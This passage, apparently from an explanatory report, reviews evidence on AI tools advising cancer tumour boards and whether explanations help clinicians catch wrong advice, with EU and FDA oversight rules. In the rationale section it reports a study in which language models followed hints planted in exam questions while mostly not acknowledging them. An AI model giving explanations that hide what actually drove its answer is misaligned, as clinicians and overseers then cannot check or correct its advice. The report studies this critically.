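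| Milan, in The ASCO Post | 58 | 72% of statements correct, 6% harmful | No, four oncologists only rated the output |
| Trial matching, in ESMO Daily Reporter | 108 | 41 of 47 proposed matches correct | No sign of it; researchers compared the AI with experts |

GPT-5.5's high score partly reflects how Dindelegan and colleagues set up the comparison. The model agreed with the reference plan on hormone treatment, radiotherapy and targeted drugs for every patient. But the researchers based the reference for these treatments on international guidelines, with confirmation from the coordinating surgeon, and had told the model to follow such guidelines. The case summaries also included any drug treatment the patient had received before surgery, which revealed part of the answer to one of the eight questions. Agreement was lowest, at 80.2%, on breast reconstruction, where a woman's wishes and the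 surgeon's skills matter a great deal.

In the Hyderabad study, when the AI's plan and the team's plan partly agreed, assessors preferred the AI's in 21 cases and the team's in 14. Had the team seen the AI's suggestions, it might have improved its plans in some of the 21 cases or abandoned the better plan in some of the 14. Measuring the effect would require a study in which the team sees the AI's advice.

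The head and neck cancer team that saw language models' suggestions discovered a missed examination. ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports "fewer errors and higher agreement between professionals" in two studies where professionals had AI support. The higher agreement might not be a benefit, since professionals would also agree if they all followed the same bad suggestion.

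In the lung cancer study by Wang and colleagues, doctors saw an AI's advice, but they worked alone, and each planned treatment for one set of patients with the advice and a different set without it. The study therefore compares finished plans and can't show whether any doctor changed a decision after seeing the advice.

The system lists several possible treatments and the conditions each would require. In one example, a 68-year-old who depended on oxygen had lung cancer that had probably returned. The system put cautious radiotherapy first, listed the tests that could rule it out, and gave gentler care as the fallback. For Mrs Avery, a similar plan would make surgery depend on a new breathing test and specify what to do if she failed it.

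The AI's biggest advantage over reference material alone, 8.6 points out of 100, was in how fully doctors described the possible treatments and the conditions for each. Fuller descriptions may well be useful, but the score measures how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan covers. If two doctors chose the same treatment for the same patient, the one who wrote down more conditions would score higher. The result therefore doesn't establish that any patient would have been treated differently.

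The AI's own plans were shorter than those of the doctors who used it, but scored 19 points higher. The doctors may have left out good advice, but AI models did the scoring and may give higher scores to AI-style writing. Several of the study's authors, including one of the lead authors, work for Medlinker, a Chinese technology company.

### Whether patients do better

None of these studies shows that patients lived longer or had fewer complications because a team saw an AI tool's advice. Ricci-Cabello and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to improve guideline compliance in breast cancer, including the work on OncoDoc2, and found that none had measured effects on patients' health.

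Three Watson studies in Wu and colleagues' review appear to offer evidence of a benefit. Among 235 Chinese patients with stomach cancer, average survival was 30.0 months for those whose treatment matched Watson's recommendation and 16.4 months for those whose treatment did not. Two Chinese studies of bowel cancer also found better survival when treatment matched.

But these studies compared patients by whether their treatment matched Watson's recommendation, not by whether their team had used Watson. The two groups probably differed from the start. In an Indian study of 638 breast cancer patients, the odds of a match for those aged 75 or over were less than 1% of the odds for younger patients. If Watson recommended surgery for Mrs Avery and her team decided against it because of her lungs, she would count as a mismatch. If her emphysema then shortened her life, the team's decision would look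 harmful in the statistics.

The link between following guidelines and survival also doesn't prove that the treatment is the cause. Ricci-Cabello and colleagues cite their own earlier analysis, in which breast cancer patients whose treatment followed guidelines had a 33% lower risk of death at any given time. The treatment may account for some of that difference, in which case a tool that restores forgotten steps could save lives. But patients fit enough for the full guideline treatment would tend to live longer anyway.

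A trial that measured survival would have to be very large. Suppose a tool changes 13.6% of plans, as at Manipal, and every change cuts that patient's risk of dying within a few years from 30% to 20%. Across all patients, the risk falls only from 30% to 28.6%, because most plans stay the same. Researchers would need about 17,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more once they allowed for similarities between patients treated by the same team.

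Researchers could do better by concentrating on cases where the tool and the team disagree. The tool would run unseen for every patient, and whenever its recommendation differed from the team's plan, the team would be randomly assigned to see it or not. If teams changed half of their plans after seeing the recommendation, with the same benefit as before, the risk for patients in that group would fall from 30% to 25%. Detecting this difference would take about 1,250 patients in each group, but finding 2,500 disagreements could mean running the tool on well over 10,000 people. To learn whether the explanation mattered, researchers would need a third group whose teams saw it alongside the recommendation. The difference between the groups with and without the explanation would probably be smaller still, so even this trial might be too small to detect it.

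## Whether explanations protect a team from wrong advice

An AI tool that can improve a cancer team's plan can also make it worse. Many clinicians and regulators expect explanations to guard against this, and their argument is strong. A team that sees only "surgery not recommended" has to accept or reject the advice whole, but if it also sees the reasons, it can compare them with what it knows about the patient and reject a false one. Doctors can also use the reasons to justify following or overruling the tool, and a patient who objects has something specific to dispute. If explanations take little time to read, they are worth having even if they stop only one wrong recommendation in ten.

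### Four things that have to happen

An explanation stops a wrong recommendation only if the error shows in the explanation, someone on the team notices it, that person speaks, and the team changes its mind. Suppose the chances of these are 50%, 40%, 70% and 70%, each assuming that everything before it has happened. The figures are invented, but they show how quickly the losses add up:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098

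The explanation would stop about 10% of wrong recommendations. The table shows what would happen if one of the four chances rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

| What improves | Wrong recommendations stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8% |
| Every error shows in the explanation | 19.6% |
| Someone notices every error that shows | 24.5% |
| Whoever notices always speaks | 14.0% |
| The team always changes its mind | 14.0% |

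Even if explanations exposed every error, they would stop only about a fifth of them. Mrs Avery's out-of-date breathing test got through all four stages because poor lung function was at the top of the list and the oncologist happened to remember that a new result was due. If her age had been at the top, nobody would have had a reason to ask about the test.

Explanations can also lead a team to accept wrong advice it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice on 100 patients, and a team without explanations rejects it for 30 of them. If explanations lead the team to reject the advice for seven of the other 70 patients but accept it for seven of the original 30, the team still rejects only 30 errors. In the 2024 melanoma study, agreement with wrong diagnoses was about five percentage points higher with explanations, though the difference could be due to chance.

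### Errors that the explanation hides

An explanation may omit the error, partly because different methods can explain the same prediction differently. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) explained the output of QCancer, a British formula that estimates a patient's risk of having cancer. Their example was an invented 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had indigestion and trouble swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer at 31.9%.

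One of their methods, called occlusion, resets one factor to a healthy value, leaves the others unchanged and measures how far the risk falls. By this method, difficulty swallowing accounted for 30.8 percentage points of her risk, age for 28.7, indigestion for 22.1, smoking for 17.7 and loss of appetite for 11.3, while her weight lowered it by 2.2. These add up to 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because the factors amplify each other and removing any one of them removes much of the risk. SHAP selected the same six factors but gave them very different values, because it divides their shared effect among them.

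Only the occlusion figure shows how much the risk would fall if the swallowing problem turned out to be a recording mistake, though neither method is wrong. A team that doesn't know which method its tool uses could easily misjudge how much one doubtful fact matters.

Clinicians may not mind such conflicts. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care and showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a hospital patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed three reasons for the same correct warning. For one patient, the main reason from one method was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, but the other method did not list that sign. For another patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently.

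The disagreement did not bother most participants as long as the warning was right. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. This makes sense for an alert, because a nurse who gets one examines the patient at the bedside, whatever the stated reason. A treatment recommendation does not lead to the same check. If a tool advises against surgery and gives Mrs Avery's lungs as the reason when the model actually relied on her age, the team may order a breathing test that has nothing to do with the problem. Similarly, one senior doctor in the study would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or a dose.

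All the warnings in the interviews were correct, so the study can't show whether conflicting reasons would help clinicians spot a false warning. It does suggest that clinicians judge an explanation largely by whether it fits what they already think. One doctor, for example, preferred the method that "fits with my ground truth".

Designers can make this worse by changing explanations to fit medical knowledge. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that recommends insulin doses for people in hospital. Its early explanations often contradicted medical knowledge, so the researchers added rules to the explanation software, for example to stop it from giving too much weight to missing records. Agreement between the explanations' top ten factors and the ones experts picked rose from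 58.6% to 80.6%.

The rules changed the formula that produces the explanations, not the model that picks the dose. If that model did give too much weight to missing records, the corrected explanation would hide the problem. The experts rated the new explanations as more correct, but they were judging whether each reason made medical sense, not whether it was faithful to the model. When a model's reasoning is absurd, an explanation that shows this is more useful for catching errors than one that sounds sensible.

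### What a written rationale leaves out

Language models have the same problem in a more persuasive form. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested whether three commercial models, when explaining their answers to medical exam questions, would mention hints planted in the questions. The models tended to follow the hints, and two of the three almost never acknowledged doing so. Accuracy held steady when the questions were laid out to favour a wrong answer, which suggests that newer models resist some of the tricks that fooled older ones.

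In a cancer meeting, the hint might come from a colleague. If the referral letter for Mrs Avery includes the phrase "probably for palliative care", that phrase could sway a language model to recommend the same plan and justify it with her age, lungs and weight loss. The team would see what looked like an independent opinion, even though it partly repeated the letter.

Researchers can test a rationale by deleting parts of it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which Afolabi and colleagues removed the steps of a model's medical reasoning one at a time. They counted a step as a cause of the answer only if the answer changed without it. This test is useful, but if two reasons are each enough to support an answer, removing either one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

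Asking the same model again or asking a second model doesn't settle the matter. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 American medical exam questions, found that models can give consistent or matching answers even when their reasoning differs or was made up to fit the answer. This is another reason to be cautious about tools that simulate a panel of specialists.

These studies used exam questions with a fixed set of answers. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for treatment plans in cancer meetings, so the 50% chance that an error shows in the explanation is a guess. The chance probably varies a lot between tools. In a guideline tool such as OncoDoc2, the path through the decision tree produces the recommendation, so a wrong answer to one of the tree's questions will be on that path.

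### Errors in plain sight

The best test of whether clinicians notice AI errors comes from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately included them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine written cases, and the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

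The explanation was a heatmap of the chest X-ray showing which areas the model had used. Some models were reasonably accurate, while others were deliberately biased, such as by rating pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Their heatmaps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as bones that had lost density with age.

| AI shown | Change from clinicians' unaided accuracy (about 73%) |
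|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Reasonably accurate model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The explanations did not undo the harm caused by the biased models. This seriously weakens the argument that explanations are a safeguard, because the error was visible on the screen and the clinicians still missed it. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. To catch this error, they had to see a highlighted bone, realize that the model was using it as a sign of age, and conclude that the pneumonia rating was unsound.

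A plainer explanation, such as "age over 80 raised the probability of pneumonia", might have done better because it is much easier to interpret. But a clinician might also have accepted it, because pneumonia is common in old people. The role of age in the Southampton model is just as ambiguous.

A smaller study, *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations neither helped nor hurt physicians when the AI was wrong. The researchers asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each. Depending on the image, the physicians saw no AI advice, the AI's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a heatmap, or the diagnosis with four other X-rays that doctors had confirmed as examples of it. The researchers chose images so that the AI would be wrong a third of the time.

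| | Physicians right when the AI was right | Physicians right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis with heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis with comparison X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The right-hand column doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the physicians trusted the AI too much, because they did just as badly on the same kind of image without AI. The images the software got wrong were probably hard for everyone. The column does show that neither type of explanation helped, although the margins of error are wide enough that a moderate benefit is possible.

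The comparison X-rays were meant to let physicians check the AI's answer, but they showed only examples of the diagnosis the AI had proposed. A physician looking at four confirmed cases of a collapsed lung may see a resemblance to the patient's X-ray even when the diagnosis is wrong, while an example of the correct diagnosis would reveal the mistake. A cancer tool has the same weakness if the only similar patients it shows are those who had the recommended treatment.

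### When the explanation itself is faulty

A study by He and colleagues tested the reverse problem, in which the advice stays the same but the reasons are nonsense. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients, first on their own, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against an expert panel, fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with the explanation as well, though the last improvement was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose at each stage, from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

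For ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that factors appeared with the wrong effects, and did not tell the clinicians. This reduced the benefit of the AI's help and in some cases made it harmful. The effect was strongest for the four junior clinicians, who had also gained most from the unshuffled explanations.

The size and meaning of this effect are uncertain. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. If a doctor noticed that an explanation made no sense and became less sure of the dose, the score could fall even though the doubt was justified. Separate accuracy figures would have shown whether the faulty explanations led to worse doses, although with eight clinicians and ten cases the evidence would still have been weak.

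The result suggests that a poor explanation could also harm patients by leading a cancer team to reject good advice. For example, a tool could recommend the right treatment for Mrs Avery but give a garbled reason, and the team could then turn the treatment down. The four-stage calculation includes only the wrong recommendations that a team stops, so a full account would need to subtract the right ones that the team rejects.

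### Reasons that a team can check

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a reason for these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model works. In their clearest example, an AI answers that a maze has a way through. Without help, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws the path, the person can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

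Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and asked whether people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than both people alone and the AI alone. These people did better in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let them verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

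The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. The five successes involved trivia, mazes and questions with findable answers. The only medical task on the list, the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, was among the failures. Fok and Weld's standard is also higher than a cancer team needs, because an explanation could help a team reject more bad advice without making the team better than the tool.

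They even call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to such decisions. This is true for the maze, because a correct path proves the answer however the AI found it. In a treatment decision, a team can look up the date of a breathing test, but it can't check whether the model gave the result a sensible weight or relied on something that isn't on the list. To catch those errors, the team needs a faithful explanation, and the evidence above suggests that it often can't tell whether it has one.

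Explanations therefore seem most likely to protect a team when a model's advice rests on wrong facts. They protect less when the model has combined correct facts badly, and hardly at all when it was never given a relevant fact, such as what Mrs Avery told the nurse.

### Saying it aloud

The 70% chance that someone who notices an error will mention it may be too high, given that 71% of doctors in the Australian survey had not voiced dissent. The survey figure doesn't translate directly into a chance per error, but if only 30% of people who noticed an error mentioned it, the explanation in the example would stop about 4% of wrong recommendations.

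A printed reason may give a quiet team member something to cite, but it can also make it harder to speak up. One junior doctor told Rahman and colleagues that such tools become "kind of bargaining chips between clinical team", because people trust data in black and white more than someone's gut feeling. A nurse with only a vague worry about Mrs Avery would have to argue against a percentage and a ranked list.

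Whether the team then changes its plan depends partly on how free it feels to do so. Clinicians in the studies covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* wanted to be able to override a tool that seemed wrong. Some feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where a clinician disagreed. Others feared that novices would automatically follow the tool's advice. No study has measured how often a cancer team reverses a plan because a member found a fault in an AI's explanation, so the 70% for this stage is not based on data.

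### Validation or explanation

Some critics have concluded that hospitals should stop relying on explanations at the bedside. The best known is Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports her argument, from a 2020 talk, that people tend to trust a system more when it comes with an explanation, even if it is less accurate. In one experiment she cited, people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when it showed its formula than when it didn't.

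Distrust of AI does not protect experts from wrong advice either. In her own research, experts rated advice they believed came from an AI as less reliable than human advice, yet it influenced their decisions just as much. She argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population. In her account, explanations are still useful, but to the people who audit the model.

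Ghassemi made the argument again in 2021 with Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that explanations can help people understand a model in general but fail for an individual patient. In this account, the user usually can't tell whether the explanation of one prediction is sensible and falls back on intuition. Other critics point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs work, and argue that hospitals should ask for the same kind of evidence for software.

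*To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Babic and colleagues call the resulting false impression of having understood the model "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

In response to these criticisms, Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that a hospital can demand both. They also think the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. When a heatmap highlights part of a scan, nobody knows whether the model detected a kidney there or something else. But a blood glucose reading in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether it should affect the model's advice.

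This is encouraging for cancer teams, whose tools mostly use records, and it fits the results of the biased-model experiment, which used heatmaps. But it is only a prediction. In the study by Naiseh's team, seeing reasons for chemotherapy recommendations did not make the 41 cancer prescribers better at identifying incorrect recommendations. An explanation with a clear meaning therefore seems necessary, but not sufficient, to protect a team from wrong advice.

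They also reject the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, because a complex device can fail in ways that its user needs to recognise. They would deal with biased reading of explanations the same way, by training users. Training might well help, though none of the experiments here shows that it does. The paper declares that Giovanni Cinà worked part-time for the company Pacmed during the research.

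The strongest argument for explanations is that they can help outside the meeting. Developers can use them to discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. Clinicians who see odd reasons can report them, and enough reports may reveal a fault that no single team could have proved. Trials are slow, often leave out the kind of patient a hospital treats, and go out of date. Watson's recommendations matched those of one Korean hospital far less often after the country started to pay for newer drugs, and a good trial from the year before would not have predicted the drop.

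Ghassemi and Cinà both want explanations for audit, so they agree more on this point than their titles suggest. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds wide support for using explanations to look for bias. It also records the worry that an explanation produced after the event can justify a biased decision and give false security. An auditor is more likely than a team to avoid this problem, because an auditor can compare thousands of explanations and has longer than the team's three minutes. The feedback sessions in which the Southampton team discovered the role of age were this kind of audit.

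Explanations may also matter to patients. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* lists informed consent, shared decisions and accountability among the reasons supporters give for explainability. These reasons would hold even if explanations never caught an error in a meeting. Sharing an explanation with the patient may also give the team another chance to catch an error. If the treating doctor tells Mrs Avery that the tool's advice was based on a poor lung test result, she may reply that she had pneumonia when the test was done.

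To contest a decision, a patient often needs something simpler than what researchers build. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes four things that Ploug and Holm think a patient should be able to ask about: how the AI used personal data, whether it may be biased, how well it performs, and how large a part it played in the decision. A list of SHAP values doesn't fully answer any of these questions. A hospital could answer most of them with a page of plain text and an honest meeting record, so the case for letting patients contest decisions supports disclosure in general more than it supports any particular explanation method.

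The argument from accountability also has a problem, because doctors who miss a flaw in the advice look more responsible if the tool showed its reasons than if it gave only a recommendation. That would be fair if they had a real chance to find the flaw, but the biased-model experiment suggests that they often would not have one.

### What the law asks of the reader

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale. Many tools that recommend cancer treatment would qualify. Article 13 requires makers to design these systems so that users can interpret the output, and to supply instructions covering accuracy, limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

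Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither article requires feature attribution or any other particular kind of explanation. Cinà and colleagues favour that sort of flexibility. They doubt that explanation methods are mature enough for strict requirements, and suggest that makers should instead have to justify the method they choose.

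Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, including the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only to uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. It doesn't cover a cancer tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so Article 86 would probably not entitle Mrs Avery to an explanation.

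None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since 27 July had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other European laws already regulate, including medical devices.

In the United States, by contrast, Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in 2016. The Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives its current view of which software qualifies for the exemption. It replaced 2022 guidance that had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

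To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or certain other signals. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The full text, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, advises makers to describe in plain language:

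- who the tool is for, and which patients
- which patient information it uses, and how good that information has to be
- how the makers developed and tested it, on what data and with what results
- what is missing, corrupted or unexpected in this patient's data

This list combines validation with explanation, much as Cinà and colleagues recommend. In one of the guidance's examples, software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs can qualify if it identifies the studies behind the ranking, supplies their full reports, summarises how strong each one is and points to those that best match the patient. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails, despite being trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, because it doesn't disclose which information it used, how the training and test data differed, or which factors influenced the recommendation.

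The guidance also recognises automation bias. It excludes software for urgent decisions because a professional probably wouldn't have time to review the basis for its advice. In the chemotherapy example, it assumes the user has "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies.

That reasoning overlooks how little time a cancer meeting has for each patient. The decision about Mrs Avery is not urgent, since her treatment will start days or weeks later, but her team has three minutes to discuss her case and can't read a single trial report in that time. The tool could meet the guidance even if nobody in the room reviewed anything. One member could review the evidence the day before, but neither the guidance nor the Act provides a way to check that anyone does.

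European law requires that overseers be able to interpret and override the output, and under American guidance professionals should be able to review its basis. The clinicians in the biased-model experiment could look at the heatmap, but it didn't protect them from the model's wrong advice. Under the FDA guidance, makers may sometimes need to test usability, but they aren't asked to show that clinicians spot wrong recommendations. This matters a great deal in the American system, because a reviewable basis helps to exempt a tool from FDA scrutiny. The team's ability to check the software partly replaces the FDA's check, and the experiments give little reason to think that teams are good at it.

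### Safeguards that ask less of the reader

A team has other defences against wrong advice, and some work even when the explanation hides the error. For example, the Dutch pathologist proposed that the team agree on a plan before looking at the tool's advice, so that any disagreement is obvious without anyone reading a list of factors. This doesn't help when the team and the tool make the same mistake, as they might if both relied on the surgeon's impression that Mrs Avery looked "reasonable".

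Linking to the original records is probably the easiest way to improve the explanations. A bar labelled "lung function" gives the team nothing to check. "Lung function, tested two years ago during an admission for pneumonia", with a link to the result, would let anyone in the room question it. The FDA guidance has a similar idea in an example about people with chronic lung disease, where the software shows the date of the measurement it used. Someone should follow these links while preparing the case, because there is no time during the meeting. The links only help the team check the facts that went into the model, not its reasoning.

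Ghassemi's proposal to warn doctors when a model is likely to be wrong would shift the task of spotting likely errors from the team to the software. A tool could display a warning that its training data included only ten people with dementia, or that the trial it cites enrolled nobody over 75. Simple rules like these are easy to write and understand. Automatic warnings are harder to produce, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a patient is unlike any in its training data. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà reported in 2020 that a model's own estimate of its uncertainty does not reliably detect unusual patients in medical records.

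No such warning would have caught Mrs Avery's old test result, because it was an ordinary value for a woman with emphysema. Warnings also become less effective the more often they appear. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study said that too many false alarms would erode their trust, and if a tool flagged half of a list of 31 patients, the team would soon stop reading the flags.

Local validation shows a hospital how often a tool is wrong before anyone relies on it. The hospital can run the tool for a few months without showing clinicians its output, then compare its predictions with what happened or have a panel judge its recommendations. Local validation would also persuade some of the Australian clinicians. One doctor would trust a system more quickly if it had proved better than clinicians in the same type of hospital, with similar electronic systems.

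A single hospital would have too few patients to estimate the tool's error rate precisely. If the tool is wrong for 10 of the first 100 patients, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. If 15 of those patients were over 75 and the tool was wrong for two of them, the rate for that age group could be anywhere from 4% to 38%. One hospital would need years to establish whether the tool is safe for patients like Mrs Avery, so hospitals would do better to pool their results. They would also have to repeat the evaluation whenever the software or the standard treatment changed.

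Logs can provide that continuing check. European law will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and hospitals to keep those records for at least six months. A useful log for a cancer team would contain the tool's recommendation, the explanation shown, the team's plan and, if the plan differed from the recommendation, a brief reason. Six overrides with the note "old breathing test" would reveal a fault in how the software selects test results, even if each team had treated its own case as a one-off.

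A log of overrides alone would be misleading, because it contains only the errors that teams caught. The dangerous cases, in which a team accepted bad advice, look exactly like those in which it accepted good advice. To find them, someone has to review a random sample of cases where the team and the tool agreed, using the original records and without knowing what the tool recommended.
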